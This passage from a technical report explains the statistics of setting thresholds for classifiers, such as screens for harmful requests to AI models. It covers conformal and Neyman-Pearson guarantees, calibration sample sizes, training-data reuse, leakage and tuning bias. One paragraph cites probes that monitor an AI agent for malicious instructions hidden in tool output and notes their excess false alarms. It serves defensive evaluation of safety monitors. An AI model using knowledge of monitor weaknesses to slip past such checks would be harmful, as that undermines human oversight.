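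*Neyman-Pearson multiclass classification under label noise via empirical likelihood* (2026) notes that the umbrella algorithm becomes too cautious when some labels are wrong. In the biology screen, five harmful requests mislabelled as harmless could have the five highest scores in the calibration set. The threshold would then equal a harmful request's score, which would keep false alarms low but let many harmful requests through. The risk is greatest at low false-alarm targets, where the threshold depends on only a few cases.

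A developer may also want a guarantee about the number of false alarms in a given period. *Conformal Tradeoffs* (2026) sets thresholds for a future window of a chosen length as well as for the long-run rate. To have a 95 percent chance of at most ten false alarms among the next 1,000 harmless requests, she would have to move her threshold from the fifth-highest calibration score to the fourth-highest.

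### Limits that hold for every threshold at once

The umbrella algorithm assumes that the developer fixes the target before she sees the calibration scores. Bates and colleagues removed this restriction by correcting the p-values so that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, they are valid for every target at once. Their method finds limits $b_1 \le b_2 \le \dots \le b_n$ such that, with that probability, the smallest of $n$ uniform numbers is at most $b_1$, the second smallest is at most $b_2$, and so on. It then replaces a p-value of $i/(n+1)$ with $b_i$.

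With 1,000 calibration cases and $\delta$ at 10 percent, the correction raises a p-value of 0.025 to 0.0377 and the smallest possible p-value from about 0.001 to 0.0046. For a target of 1 percent, the corrected p-values put the threshold at the fourth-highest score. The umbrella algorithm would allow the sixth-highest at the same confidence, so keeping the freedom to choose the target later raises the threshold by two ranks.

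The corrected p-values are also useful for tests that combine many requests. Ordinary conformal p-values for different requests are slightly correlated because they share a calibration set, and these correlations add up over many requests. Bates and colleagues studied Fisher's method, which combines p-values to test whether a batch contains any unusual cases. If the batch is three times the size of a large calibration set, a test with a nominal error rate of 5 percent raises a false alarm 20.5 percent of the time on average, and about 72 percent of the time or more for the worst tenth of calibration sets. Once the calibration set is fixed, the p-values of independent requests are independent, so these tests can use the corrected p-values with the same high-confidence guarantee.

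### The smallest usable calibration set

The strictest threshold the umbrella algorithm can choose is the highest calibration score. It exceeds the target only if none of the $n$ cases falls in the top $\alpha$ of the null class, which has probability $(1-\alpha)^n$. For this to be at most $\delta$, the developer needs

$$n \ge \frac{\ln \delta}{\ln(1-\alpha)}.$$

At 95 percent confidence, the high-confidence guarantee requires at least 59 calibration cases for a target false-alarm rate of 5 percent, 299 for 1 percent and 2,995 for 0.1 percent. The average guarantee requires only 19, 99 and 999. The 2,000 legitimate emails that Bista and colleagues used for calibration could therefore support an average guarantee at their lowest target, 0.1 percent, but not a high-confidence guarantee at 95 percent.

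Using the exact binomial formula matters here. Vovk also gives a simpler condition, based on Hoeffding's inequality, which adds $\sqrt{\ln(1/\delta)/(2n)}$ to the target of the average rule. With 1,000 cases and 95 percent confidence, this adds 3.9 percentage points. A developer using this condition would need about 15,000 cases before she could guarantee a 1 percent false-alarm rate at all.

The same formula applies to false accepts, but the developer then needs 59 realistic harmful requests that the classifier has never trained on, and these may be hard to find. Even if she has them, the guarantee requires her to set the threshold at the lowest of their 59 scores, which gives an average false-accept rate of 1.7 percent and flags more harmless requests. In the artificial example, a threshold with that rate flags 55 percent of harmless requests, compared with 36 percent at a false-accept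 rate of exactly 5 percent.

Medicine has the same difficulty with rare diseases. Tong, Xia and colleagues (2020), in *Neyman-Pearson classification*, discuss a well-known data set of 181 lung cancer patients, of whom 31 have mesothelioma. To limit missed mesotheliomas to 5 percent with 95 percent confidence, a doctor would need 59 mesothelioma patients just to set the threshold. Using all 31, she could guarantee a miss rate of at most 9.2 percent with 95 percent confidence, or 5 percent with 80 percent confidence, but she would have none left for training.

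They assume that both classes follow normal distributions with the same covariance, and calculate the threshold from the estimated means and covariance. This removes the minimum sample size, but the guarantee then depends on the assumption being correct. Thirty-one cases are too few to check the shape of a distribution in its tail, where the threshold lies. There is little reason to expect normally distributed scores for harmful requests to an AI model, particularly if the senders are trying to avoid detection.

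The alternative is to accept a weaker limit. Tong and colleagues introduced the umbrella algorithm and, in the same paper, applied it to forecasts of state-led mass killings. Only 60 of 6,365 observations preceded a mass killing, which left 30 for setting the threshold. With 30 cases, the lowest limit on missed killings that can be guaranteed at 90 percent confidence is 7.4 percent. They suggested 20 percent as a reasonable limit if political scientists wanted false warnings in no more than 40 percent of the other cases.

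### An upper bound for a finished system

A developer or an outside evaluator can also test a finished system on fresh cases and calculate an upper bound on its error rate. Suppose the system makes $e$ errors on $n$ independent null-class cases that had no part in building or calibrating it. The exact binomial upper bound is

$$\bar r = \max\{\, r : P(\mathrm{Bin}(n, r) \le e) \ge \delta \,\},$$

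where $\mathrm{Bin}(n, r)$ is the number of errors in $n$ cases if each has probability $r$. This is the highest error rate at which so few errors would still have a probability of at least $\delta$. The true rate is at or below the bound with probability at least $1-\delta$ over the draw of the test set. With no errors, the bound is $1-\delta^{1/n}$.

If the screen flags 10 of 1,000 fresh harmless requests, the observed false-alarm rate is 1 percent, but the 95 percent upper confidence bound on the true rate is about 1.7 percent. Showing with the same confidence that the true rate is at most 1 percent requires four or fewer flags. A screen with a true rate of 0.5 percent would fail this test about 56 percent of the time. An evaluator who wants to pass good screens as well as reject bad ones therefore needs far more than the minimum number of cases.

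Small benchmarks give weak bounds. If a screen let through all 144 harmless prompts in SecureBio's benchmark, and those prompts were a random sample of the harmless requests in question, the upper bound on its false-alarm rate would be 2.1 percent.

The umbrella algorithm uses the same calculation. A threshold at the $k$-th highest calibration score leaves $k-1$ calibration cases above it, and the algorithm accepts the threshold when the upper bound for $k-1$ errors is no more than the target. Vovk notes the close resemblance between the two results. The main difference is that a test uses the number of errors that occurred, while calibration fixes the number in advance. If a developer has already deployed the tenth-highest of 1,000 calibration scores as her threshold, nine scores lie above it, so she can claim a false-alarm rate of at most about 1.6 percent with 95 percent confidence, without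 further data.

This works only because she fixed the rank before seeing the scores. If she had put the threshold in a convenient gap after seeing the scores, she would need limits that hold for every threshold at once, such as those of Bates and colleagues. She would also need a correction if she had tested several candidate models and reported only the best.

### Whether an average guarantee is enough

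Kladny, Schölkopf and colleagues (2025), in *A Critical Perspective on Finite Sample Conformal Prediction Theory in Medical Applications*, argue that the average guarantee can give doctors a false sense of safety. They say it describes a clinic that recalibrates with fresh patients before each round of use, whereas real clinics calibrate once or rarely. This is their reply to the claim, often advertised in papers, that the guarantee holds for calibration sets of any size.

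They tested this on images of nine types of colon tissue, with conformal sets meant to contain the right type 90 percent of the time. When they calibrated on only 10 images, average coverage met the target, but 19 percent of the calibration sets gave coverage below 85 percent. They report that this shortfall disappeared with 200 images. The results match the Beta law, which gives a 20 percent chance of coverage below 85 percent with 10 images and about 1.5 percent with 200, so a shortfall is rare at the larger size but still possible.

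Kladny and colleagues also conclude that the high-confidence guarantee is useful only for very large calibration sets. This seems too pessimistic for a target like theirs. To guarantee 90 percent coverage with 95 percent confidence, a clinic needs at least 29 cases. With 200 cases, it can do so by using the 13th most extreme calibration score instead of the 20th, which raises average coverage to 93.5 percent. This makes the conformal sets larger, but they are still useful. The conclusion is more persuasive for very low error rates, where the guarantee requires at least thousands of cases. Kladny and colleagues exempt several related methods from their critique, including risk-controlling prediction sets.

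Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Tensor Neyman-Pearson Classification*, prefer high-confidence guarantees when one error is much worse than the other. They predict whether chemical compounds are harmful, with the harmful compounds as the null class. They point out that controlling the error only on average leaves a roughly 50 percent chance that the actual rate exceeds the target, which can be dangerous if the error means treating a toxic compound as safe.

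The average guarantee is more useful to someone whose errors average out. Bates and colleagues say it may satisfy someone who carries out several independent applications. A regulator overseeing a hundred developers, each with a separate calibration set of 1,000 requests, could expect about 46 to exceed a 1 percent false-alarm target, but their average rate would be very close to 1 percent. Conformal prediction also originated in a setting where calibration is continuous. Vovk notes that most of the literature studies this online mode, in which the method predicts one case at a time and learns from each answer, although most applications calibrate once and then predict in batches.

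A single developer can get some of the same benefit by recalibrating often. If she draws 1,000 fresh harmless requests every week, her average false-alarm rate over the year has a standard deviation of about 0.04 percentage points instead of 0.31. That average would still exceed 1 percent in almost half of all years, but it would exceed 1.1 percent in only about one year in a hundred. This takes 52,000 labelled requests a year. A single calibration set of that size would give the same precision from the first day, but recalibrating weekly lets the threshold follow changes in the traffic.

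## What happens when the classifier has trained on its calibration cases

Every result so far assumes that the calibration requests were not used to build the classifier. Suppose instead that a developer has 1,000 harmless requests and trains the classifier on all of them. To target a false-alarm rate of 1 percent, she then sets the threshold at the tenth-highest of their scores. The real false-alarm rate now depends on how closely the classifier has fitted those requests.

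### How training lowers the threshold

Training adjusts the classifier so that requests labelled harmless get low scores. The classifier learns features that harmless requests share, which lowers the scores of fresh harmless requests too. It also learns details peculiar to individual examples, such as an odd abbreviation or the name of a cell line, which lowers the scores of those examples only. The 1,000 known requests therefore tend to score lower than fresh ones from the same traffic. Since the threshold is one of their scores, it is too low, and more than 1 percent of fresh harmless requests score above it.

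The scoring rule therefore no longer treats calibration cases and future cases alike, which violates the second premise of the proof. *Beyond Data Splitting* (2026), which explores ways to calibrate on training data, describes the same mismatch and notes that it typically raises the error rate above the target.

Suppose the scores of fresh harmless requests follow a normal distribution with standard deviation 1. If training has lowered the scores of the known requests by half a standard deviation, a threshold meant to give a 1 percent false-alarm rate gives 3.4 percent. If it has lowered them by a full standard deviation, the rate is 9.2 percent. The relative error is larger for lower targets. With a target of 0.1 percent, the same two shifts give rates of about 0.5 and 1.8 percent, roughly 5 and 18 times the target.

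The developer cannot see this in her own data. If no scores are tied, exactly nine of her 1,000 requests lie above the threshold, however badly the classifier has overfitted. Splitting the 1,000 requests into a calibration half and a test half after training does not help. The classifier has trained on both halves, so their scores are distributed similarly, and she will measure a false-alarm rate of about 1 percent on the test half.

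For false accepts, the scores and the threshold shift in the opposite direction. Training raises the scores of known harmful requests, and the developer sets the threshold so that only about one in a hundred of them scores at or below it. That threshold is too high for new harmful requests, so too many of them pass.

### A score that memorizes its examples

As an extreme case, suppose the developer converts each request to a list of numbers and scores it by its distance from the nearest harmless training example. This is a sensible way to spot unusual requests. But if she calibrates on the same harmless examples, each one is its own nearest neighbour, so every calibration score is zero. The threshold is then also zero, and the system flags every request that is not an exact copy of a training example. The false-alarm rate on fresh harmless requests is therefore 100 percent, whether the target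 was 1 percent or 20 percent. The guarantee would have held if she had calibrated the score on held-out harmless requests.

Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019), in *Predictive inference with the jackknife+*, prove a similar result for regression, where the aim is an interval that contains the true value with a given probability. A naive method sets the interval's width from the model's errors on its training data. For any sample size $n$ and any target error rate of at least $1/(n+1)$, they construct a data distribution and a fitting method for which the naive interval never contains the true value. These examples are contrived, but they also expect the naive method to exceed its target error rate in practice.

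### How the damage depends on the amount of data

Most classifiers only partly memorize their training cases. The following example calculation, which is not from the literature, shows how the false-alarm rate depends on the number of training cases.

The classifier receives each request as a list of $d$ numbers. Harmless requests are scattered around one mean and harmful requests around another, at a distance of $\delta_m$. Each number has independent normal noise with standard deviation 1. The developer has $n$ requests from each class, computes the two averages $\bar x_{\text{harmful}}$ and $\bar x_{\text{harmless}}$, and scores a request by projecting it on their difference:

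$$w = \bar x_{\text{harmful}} - \bar x_{\text{harmless}}, \qquad f(x) = w \cdot x.$$

Let $g = d/n$. The threshold is wrong by an amount that follows in three steps.

1. Fresh harmless scores have a standard deviation equal to the length of $w$. The squared length is about $\delta_m^2 + 2g$, where $\delta_m^2$ comes from the true difference between the means and each average adds $d/n$ through its own estimation error.
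2. A known harmless request makes up one $n$-th of the average that $w$ subtracts. Its own noise, a vector $\varepsilon$, therefore enters its score as $-\varepsilon \cdot \varepsilon / n$. Since $\varepsilon \cdot \varepsilon$ is $d$ on average, the known harmless scores are lower than fresh ones by about $g$. Their spread is almost the same.
3. The threshold moves down by $g$ with them. In units of the standard deviation, this is $g/\sqrt{\delta_m^2 + 2g}$.

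If $z_\alpha$ is the point that a standard normal variable exceeds with probability $\alpha$, the result is

$$\text{false-alarm rate} \approx 1 - \Phi\!\left(z_\alpha - \frac{g}{\sqrt{\delta_m^2 + 2g}}\right).$$

The table applies this to $d = 4{,}096$, $\delta_m = 3$ and a target of 1 percent. This value of $d$ is realistic for a probe, a small classifier that takes a language model's internal activations as input, because each layer of Llama-3.1-8B produces 4,096 of them. The last three columns give the share of harmful requests that the screen misses. The last of these assumes the developer keeps the same classifier but sets its threshold on extra, held-out harmless requests.

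| Cases per class | False alarms, fresh requests | Missed, training data | Missed, fresh requests | Missed, fresh requests, held-out threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 24% | 0.3% | 14% | 71% |
| 5,000 | 1.9% | 17% | 25% | 33% |
| 50,000 | 1.1% | 24% | 25% | 26% |

Judged on its training data, the classifier with 500 cases per class looks like the best of the three, and it appears to miss only 0.3 percent of harmful requests at a false-alarm rate of 1 percent. On fresh requests, the same threshold gives 24 percent false alarms and misses 14 percent of harmful requests. A threshold that kept false alarms to 1 percent on fresh requests would miss 71 percent. The mean scores of the two classes are 5.0 standard deviations apart on the training data but only 1.8 apart on fresh requests. Even a classifier built from the exact class means would separate them by only 3 standard deviations.

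For classes of any size, the shift is $d$ divided by the number of cases in the null class, and $2g$ under the square root becomes the sum of that ratio for the two classes. Reuse therefore raises the error rate most when the null class has few cases, which is also when reuse is most tempting. Suppose the developer trains on 50,000 harmless requests and 500 harmful ones. If she reuses the harmless requests to limit false alarms to 1 percent, the real rate is barely above 1 percent. If she reuses the harmful requests to limit false accepts to 1 percent, the real rate is about 36 percent.

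The formula replaces several random quantities with their averages and assumes that the calibration set is large enough for the threshold to be close to the intended point of the score distribution. With 500 cases, the threshold is the fifth-highest score, so the rate for a particular data set could easily be several percentage points above or below 24 percent. The assumption of independent noise matters more. A real language model's activations are correlated, so they behave like a smaller number of independent features, and the overshoot for this simple classifier would probably be smaller.

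Other classifiers fit their training data more closely. With 500 requests per class and 4,096 features, a least-squares fit can give every harmless training request a score of exactly 0 and every harmful one a score of exactly 1. A threshold set on those same harmless requests is then 0, whatever the target false-alarm rate. New harmless requests would score between 0 and one half on average, so the system would flag more than half of them.

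### Measurements of training reuse

Barber and colleagues measured the effect in a simulation of least-squares regression with 100 training cases and a target coverage of 90 percent. They increased the number of features from 5 to 200. The coverage of the naive intervals fell steadily and reached zero at 100 features, where the model fits its training data perfectly and the intervals have no width.

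Standard theory gives approximate values for the points in between. When $d$ coefficients are fitted to $n$ cases, the error variance is lower than the noise variance by a fraction $d/n$ on the training cases and higher by a fraction of about $d/(n-d-1)$ on new cases. For data like theirs, coverage should be about 81 percent with 20 features, 59 percent with 50 and 25 percent with 80. Coverage falls because the intervals are too narrow for the noise and are centred on worse predictions.

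They then fitted ridge regression (a linear method that keeps its coefficients small), random forests and neural networks to real data on crime rates, blog comments and the use of medical services, with 200 training cases each time. Coverage fell below 90 percent for the naive intervals in some of these settings, but stayed close to 90 percent for split conformal prediction, which calibrates on held-out cases.

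Dewolf (2024), in *A comparative study of conformal prediction methods for valid uncertainty quantification*, trained regression models on all the available data and then calibrated their intervals on the same data. For some models coverage fell, as expected, but the intervals also became much wider on average. The widening is harder to explain, because small training errors should make intervals narrower. Some other feature of those models probably contributed, so the experiment is only weak evidence about the size of the effect of reusing data. In a second experiment, Dewolf kept the calibration data separate but used 75 percent of the data for training instead of 50 percent. The intervals became 7 percent narrower on average, with no significant change in coverage. A developer with a large calibration set can therefore get some of the benefit of more training data by moving some calibration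 cases to the training set, without using any case for both purposes.

The clearest figures come from a 2026 paper by Song, Kluger and colleagues. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* studies a related statistic, the confidence interval for a regression coefficient, rather than a classifier's error rate. The method it examines estimates a coefficient from many machine predictions and corrects the estimate using a smaller set of true values. If the model has trained on that smaller set, its errors there are misleadingly small, and the confidence interval is too narrow.

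The experiment used 46,418 records of house prices to estimate how price depends on income, night-time light and road length. A model built from decision trees predicted the prices. In the reuse condition, the model trained on the 1,000 labelled records used for the correction as well as a varying number of separate records. The table gives the percentage of 200 runs in which a nominal 90 percent interval contained the true coefficient.

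| Training data | Intercept | Income | Night-time light | Road length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 23,000 separate + 1,000 reused | 91.5 | 91.5 | 92.0 | 93.0 |
| 4,600 separate + 1,000 reused | 72.5 | 83.0 | 70.0 | 92.5 |
| 1,000 separate + 1,000 reused | 47.0 | 51.0 | 54.0 | 88.0 |
| 1,000 separate, none reused | 90.0 | 94.0 | 89.0 | 96.5 |

When half the training data was reused, coverage fell to about 50 percent for three of the four coefficients. The intervals from the model that reused data were about a third as wide as those from the model trained only on separate records. With 23,000 separate records, reuse no longer had a visible effect. This agrees with the mean-difference calculation, in which each case has less influence on its own score as the training set grows. However, the price model had only four inputs, so having few features does not prevent the problem if the model is flexible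 enough to fit individual cases.

None of these experiments measured the false-alarm rate of a neural classifier calibrated on its own training cases. Researchers who build probes already guard against this problem. For example, *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026), which uses probes to detect language model errors, avoids overfitting its thresholds by setting them on scores from probes that had not trained on the case being scored. Using calibration data only to decide when to stop training is a weaker form of reuse, and *Concise and Logically Consistent Conformal Sets for Neuro-Symbolic Concept-Based Models* (2026) reports no visible harm from it in a neural model.

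### Training on the other class

A developer who wants to limit false alarms can train on every harmful request she has without weakening the guarantee. Training on harmful requests doesn't make the classifier treat the harmless calibration requests differently from a new harmless request, so the proof still applies. The umbrella algorithm relies on this when it trains on all the cases from the class not used for calibration.

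Holding back harmful requests that the guarantee does not need can make the screen miss more harmful requests. In the mean-difference example, with 50,000 harmless training requests and a threshold set on held-out requests for 1 percent false alarms, a screen trained on 500 harmful requests misses 56 percent of new ones, while a screen trained on 250 misses 71 percent. The developer still needs to hold back some harmful requests for the test set, because testing on those used in training would overstate how well the screen works.

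The harmful examples must also be independent of the harmless calibration requests. If an expert writes each harmful example by changing a few words in a calibration request, much as the biosecurity benchmark described earlier pairs a toxin with its antitoxin, the classifier learns to give high scores to text that closely resembles the calibration set. This probably raises the calibration scores and therefore the threshold. False alarms would stay below the target, but the screen would miss more harmful requests than necessary.

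### Overlap that nobody intended

A developer can reuse data without knowing it. The training and calibration sets may contain almost the same question from two different people, or requests from the same laboratory. Many screens are also built on a language model trained on a large part of the internet, which may include the source of the calibration requests.

Adame, Csillag and Goedert (2025), in *Image Super-Resolution with Guarantees via Conformal Generative Models*, derive a limit on the damage when only part of the calibration set has leaked. Their system marks which parts of an artificially sharpened image a user can trust, and they point out that it is hard to find calibration images that a model trained on internet-scale data has never seen. If $n_{\text{leaked}}$ calibration cases come from the training data and $n_{\text{new}}$ do not, the average error is at most

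$$\alpha \cdot \frac{n_{\text{new}} + n_{\text{leaked}} + 1}{n_{\text{new}} + 1}.$$

In the worst case for false alarms, every leaked request scores below all the others, so none of them helps set the threshold. With 1,000 calibration requests and a target of 1 percent, the developer still uses the tenth-highest score, but it is now the tenth-highest among only the requests that did not leak. This worst case occurs with the nearest-neighbour score, which gives every leaked request a score of zero.

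The next table shows the worst case for 1,000 calibration requests. The last column is based on the same reasoning, but for the high-confidence rule, which uses the fifth-highest score.

| Leaked requests | Average rule: false-alarm rate | High-confidence rule: chance that the rate exceeds 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 2.9% |
| 100 | 1.1% | 5.4% |
| 500 | 2.0% | 44% |
| 900 | 9.9% | over 99% |

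A few leaked cases therefore weaken the average guarantee only slightly, and even if half the set has leaked, the false-alarm rate at most doubles. Adame and colleagues reasonably describe their method as somewhat robust. The high-confidence guarantee is more fragile, since 500 leaked cases raise its allowed chance of failure from 5 percent to 44 percent. Calculating the bound also requires knowing how many cases have leaked, and a developer who builds on someone else's language model usually does not know this.

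Near-duplicates have most of the effect of exact copies. In the mean-difference example, suppose the developer calibrates on 500 paraphrases, one for each harmless training request, and the noise in each paraphrase has a correlation of 0.9 with the noise in its original. The shift in the scores is then 90 percent as large as with exact copies, and the false-alarm rate is 19 percent instead of 24 percent. A search for identical text would find no overlap between the paraphrases and the training requests.

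The remedy is to divide the data by source rather than by individual case. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026), which tests systems that look for errors in mathematical proofs, does this to limit how often a checker rejects a valid solution. It calibrated the rejection threshold on 100 valid solutions to Putnam competition problems, and none of those problems appeared in the test set. With the limit at 5 percent, one checker rejected 2 of 50 valid test solutions and caught 45 of 58 faulty ones. If the calibration set had included other solutions to the test problems, the test could not have shown how the threshold would work on new problems.

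Removing every resemblance between the training and calibration sets can make the threshold too strict, though. The guarantee requires calibration requests to resemble the training data as much as future requests will, and some future requests will repeat familiar questions. If a fifth of harmless traffic consists of standard questions that the classifier has trained on and almost never flags, a fifth of the calibration set should consist of them too. Without them, the threshold would give a false-alarm rate of about 0.8 percent instead of 1 percent, and the classifier would catch somewhat fewer harmful requests. For the guarantee to hold for users who are new to the system, the developer needs calibration requests from users who supplied no training data.

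Excess false alarms in testing can have causes other than data reuse. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, tested probes that monitor an AI agent and raise an alarm when it may be about to follow a malicious instruction hidden in a tool's output. Gao's rules forbid splitting related cases across the training, calibration and test sets. Even so, two monitors with thresholds set for a 10 percent false-alarm rate had rates of 18.7 and 20.0 percent on the test cases, which Gao describes as a mismatch between the calibration and test data. The mean-difference classifier with 4,096 features would show the same excess if a developer reused about 2,700 cases per class.

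A developer can tell the two causes apart by scoring a fresh batch of harmless requests from the same source and period as the training data. If those requests score higher than the calibration set, the classifier has probably fitted its calibration cases. If their scores match the calibration set's and only the later traffic scores higher, the traffic has changed.

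## Tuning and choosing models on the calibration set

A developer who keeps her calibration requests out of the main training set may still use them to choose the best of several finished classifiers, decide when to stop training, rescale the scores, or retrain only the last layer. Each use makes the final score depend on the calibration requests, so the basic proof no longer applies. But picking one of ten classifiers offers far fewer ways to fit individual requests than adjusting thousands of weights. In experiments, the loss of coverage ranges from almost nothing to about 20 percentage points.

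### Choosing the luckiest classifier

Suppose a developer has 100 classifiers that separate harmful from harmless requests equally well. She scores the same 1,000 harmless calibration requests with each classifier and sets its threshold at the tenth-highest score, for a target false-alarm rate of 1 percent. She then measures how many harmful requests each classifier catches, using a sample large enough for an accurate estimate, and deploys the one that catches the most.

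Each threshold's true false-alarm rate differs from 1 percent by chance. Since the classifiers are equally good, one can catch more harmful requests than another only if its threshold happens to be too low, and then it also raises more false alarms. The developer who picks the classifier with the highest catch rate therefore also picks the one with the highest false-alarm rate, which is a selection bias. If the chance errors of the 100 thresholds are independent, the chosen classifier has an average false-alarm rate of about 2 percent, twice the target. With ten classifiers, the average is about 1.5 percent. As with training reuse, she cannot detect the problem from her calibration data.

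Real candidates usually make similar mistakes, which reduces the bias. If every two of the 100 classifiers share three quarters of the harmless requests in their top 1 percent, the excess is about half as large, and the average false-alarm rate is about 1.5 percent. The bias is also smaller if one candidate is clearly the best, because luck is then less likely to decide which one is chosen.

Liang, Zhu and Barber (2026), in *Conformal prediction after data-dependent model selection*, measured selection bias in simulated regression problems. They fitted each model to a random tenth of 300 features, chose the model with the narrowest prediction intervals on the calibration cases, and calibrated it on the same cases. The target coverage was 90 percent. With 100 calibration cases, coverage was 89.9 percent when they chose between two models, 84.9 percent with 100 models and 83.7 percent with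 1,600. With 200 models, coverage rose from 81.1 percent with 50 calibration cases to 89.8 percent with 600.

Only 15 of the 300 features affected the outcome in those simulations, so some models were better than others. In another version, all 300 features mattered equally, which made the models much more alike in quality. The best of 1,600 models then had only 81.5 percent coverage.

### How much different kinds of tuning cost

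Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Parametric Scaling Law of Tuning Bias in Conformal Prediction*, compared several kinds of tuning on image classifiers. The conformal method gives each image a set of labels, which should contain the correct label 90 percent of the time. They applied each tuning method twice, once with separate sets for tuning and calibration and once with the same set for both. For each version they measured the coverage gap,

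$$\mathrm{CovGap} = \left| (1-\alpha) - P(\text{the set contains the correct label}) \right|,$$

and they define the tuning bias as the gap with a shared set minus the gap with separate sets. Because the gap is an absolute value, it does not show whether coverage was too high or too low, but overfitting would make it too low.

Temperature scaling adjusts one number. Vector scaling adjusts two numbers per class, one that multiplies the class's score and one that is added to it. For the most extensive tuning, Zeng and colleagues attached an extra layer to a finished network and trained only that layer, with a loss function that rewards small label sets. They also tried a version of the layer constrained to keep each image's classes in their original order. The table gives the tuning bias in percentage points. CIFAR-100 has 100 image classes and ImageNet has 1,000.

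| Tuning method | CIFAR-100, 2,500 calibration images | ImageNet, 5,000 calibration images |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling | 0.14 | 0.04 |
| Vector scaling | 1.13 | 6.63 |
| Extra layer | 5.5 | 21.3 |
| Extra layer that keeps the order of classes | 0.04 | 0.02 |

If the bias is entirely lost coverage, the error rate on ImageNet rises from 10 percent to about 17 percent with vector scaling and to about 31 percent with the extra layer. The result for the extra layer may depend heavily on the set-up, because the paper's appendix describes the same method's bias as generally small.

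In another comparison, with 1,000 CIFAR-100 images, Zeng and colleagues found little bias from several simpler methods. One of them combines three scores with weights that vary in steps of 0.1, which gives 66 candidates to choose from.

For vector scaling on ImageNet, adjusting all of the parameters instead of 60 percent of them increased the bias by more than half, and enlarging the calibration set from 6,000 to 10,000 images reduced it by about half. Both changes are roughly consistent with a bias proportional to the number of parameters divided by the number of cases. The table fits this pattern too. Vector scaling has 0.08 parameters per calibration image on CIFAR-100 and 0.4 on ImageNet, five times as many, and its bias is about six times as large on ImageNet. The same ratio determined the shift in the mean-difference example.

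### Rescaling that costs nothing

When there are only two classes, temperature scaling has no tuning bias at all. Let $z$ be the classifier's raw output for "harmful" minus its raw output for "harmless". Temperature scaling with constant $\lambda$ converts this into the probability

$$p_\lambda = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z/\lambda}},$$

which increases with $z$ for every positive $\lambda$. Whatever value of $\lambda$ the developer chooses, the order of the requests stays the same, so a threshold at the tenth-highest score flags the same ones. Both the average and the high-confidence guarantees therefore still hold, even if she fitted $\lambda$ to the calibration set.

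The same argument covers any rescaling that never reverses the order of two scores. Isotonic regression can make different scores equal, but if the system flags only requests with scores strictly above the threshold, these ties can only reduce false alarms.

With more than two classes, temperature scaling keeps the order of the classes for each image, but it can change which of two images has the higher score for its correct class. This is why the table shows a small bias from temperature scaling.

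A developer can also change the order of requests in a two-class screen without intending to. If she fits one temperature to English requests and another to French ones, an English request that used to score higher than a French one may now score lower. Tuning the weights in an average of two classifiers' scores can also change the order. In both cases the ranking depends on the calibration requests, so the false-alarm guarantee may no longer hold if she uses the same requests to set the threshold.

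### Bounds on tuning bias

For a list of $M$ candidates fixed in advance and $n$ independent calibration cases, Zeng and colleagues prove that

$$\text{tuning bias} \le \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2M)}{2n}} + \frac{1}{\sqrt{2n}\sqrt{\ln(2M)}}.$$

The proof has three steps.

1. Take one candidate. For every possible threshold, compare the share of calibration scores at or below it with the true share in future cases. The probability that the largest difference exceeds $u$ is at most $2e^{-2nu^2}$, by a standard result called the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality.
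2. The probability that this happens for at least one of the $M$ candidates is at most $2Me^{-2nu^2}$. If no candidate has a difference above $u$, the chosen one doesn't either, however the developer chose it.
3. This limit falls below 1 when $u$ passes $\sqrt{\ln(2M)/(2n)}$, which is the first term of the bound. Adding up the remaining probability for larger values of $u$ gives the second term.

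With 100 candidates and 1,000 calibration requests, the bound is 6.1 percentage points, so a target of 1 percent guarantees only an average false-alarm rate of at most about 7 percent. The bound is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of calibration requests, so reducing it to 0.1 points would take about 3.7 million of them.

The bias is usually much smaller than the bound. In the simulation with 100 models and 100 cases, the bound is 19 points and coverage fell by 5 points. The bound is particularly loose for low targets because it covers every threshold, including those in the middle of the distribution, where chance errors are largest. With 1,000 cases, the share of scores above a fixed point has a standard deviation of 1.6 percentage points at the median but 0.3 points at the top 1 percent. In the example of 100 equally good classifiers with independent errors, the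 excess was about 1 point, a sixth of the bound.

For tuning that adjusts $d$ numbers continuously, Zeng and colleagues give the bound

$$\text{tuning bias} \le C\sqrt{\frac{d+1}{n}},$$

where $C$ is a constant that does not depend on the problem. They do not give its value, so a developer cannot use the bound to calculate a sample size. The bound also decreases more slowly than the measured bias did. Increasing the calibration set from 6,000 to 10,000 images reduces the bound by only 23 percent.

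The proof also appears to need a stronger assumption. It limits the VC dimension, the largest number of cases that the tuned scores and a threshold can divide in every possible way, to $d+1$, assuming only that each case's score is bounded and changes continuously with the parameters. The score $\sin(\lambda x)$ meets both conditions with a single parameter, but its VC dimension is infinite. The bound is more plausible for simple families such as vector scaling, but having few parameters is not enough to ensure a small bias.

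### Does simple tuning need a separate set?

Zeng and colleagues argue that some established methods no longer need a separate set for tuning. One such method comes with a recommendation to use extra data for choosing two settings of its score, but Zeng and colleagues say their findings allow a developer to choose those settings directly on the calibration set.

There is a good case for tuning on the calibration set when the target error rate is around 10 percent. The measured biases for one-parameter tuning are at most 0.14 percentage points, whereas setting aside separate data for tuning leaves less for calibration. At a target of 1 percent, a developer who reserves half of her 1,000 calibration requests for tuning raises the standard deviation of her true false-alarm rate from 0.31 to 0.44 percentage points. A very small bias could be better than that much added uncertainty.

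But a bias that is negligible at a 10 percent target may matter at a much lower one. An excess of 0.14 points would raise a 1 percent false-alarm rate by about a seventh and would more than double a rate of 0.1 percent. The excess would probably be smaller at those targets because chance errors in the threshold are smaller there, but these errors shrink more slowly than the target. The next table shows this for equally good classifiers with independent errors and 1,000 calibration requests. Each cell gives the average true false-alarm rate of the classifier that catches the largest number of harmful requests.

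| Target | One classifier | Best of 10 | Best of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10.0% | 11.5% | 12.5% |
| 1% | 1.0% | 1.5% | 2.0% |
| 0.1% | 0.10% | 0.29% | 0.52% |

Choosing the best of 100 candidates raises the error rate by a quarter at the highest target and to about five times the target at the lowest.

Choosing among classifiers this way weakens the high-confidence guarantee even more. Setting the threshold at the fifth-highest of 1,000 calibration scores gives each classifier a 2.9 percent chance of exceeding a 1 percent false-alarm target. With 100 independent classifiers, the chance that at least one exceeds the target is about 95 percent. The developer's rule picks the classifier with the highest false-alarm rate, so the chosen classifier has that same 95 percent chance of exceeding the target.

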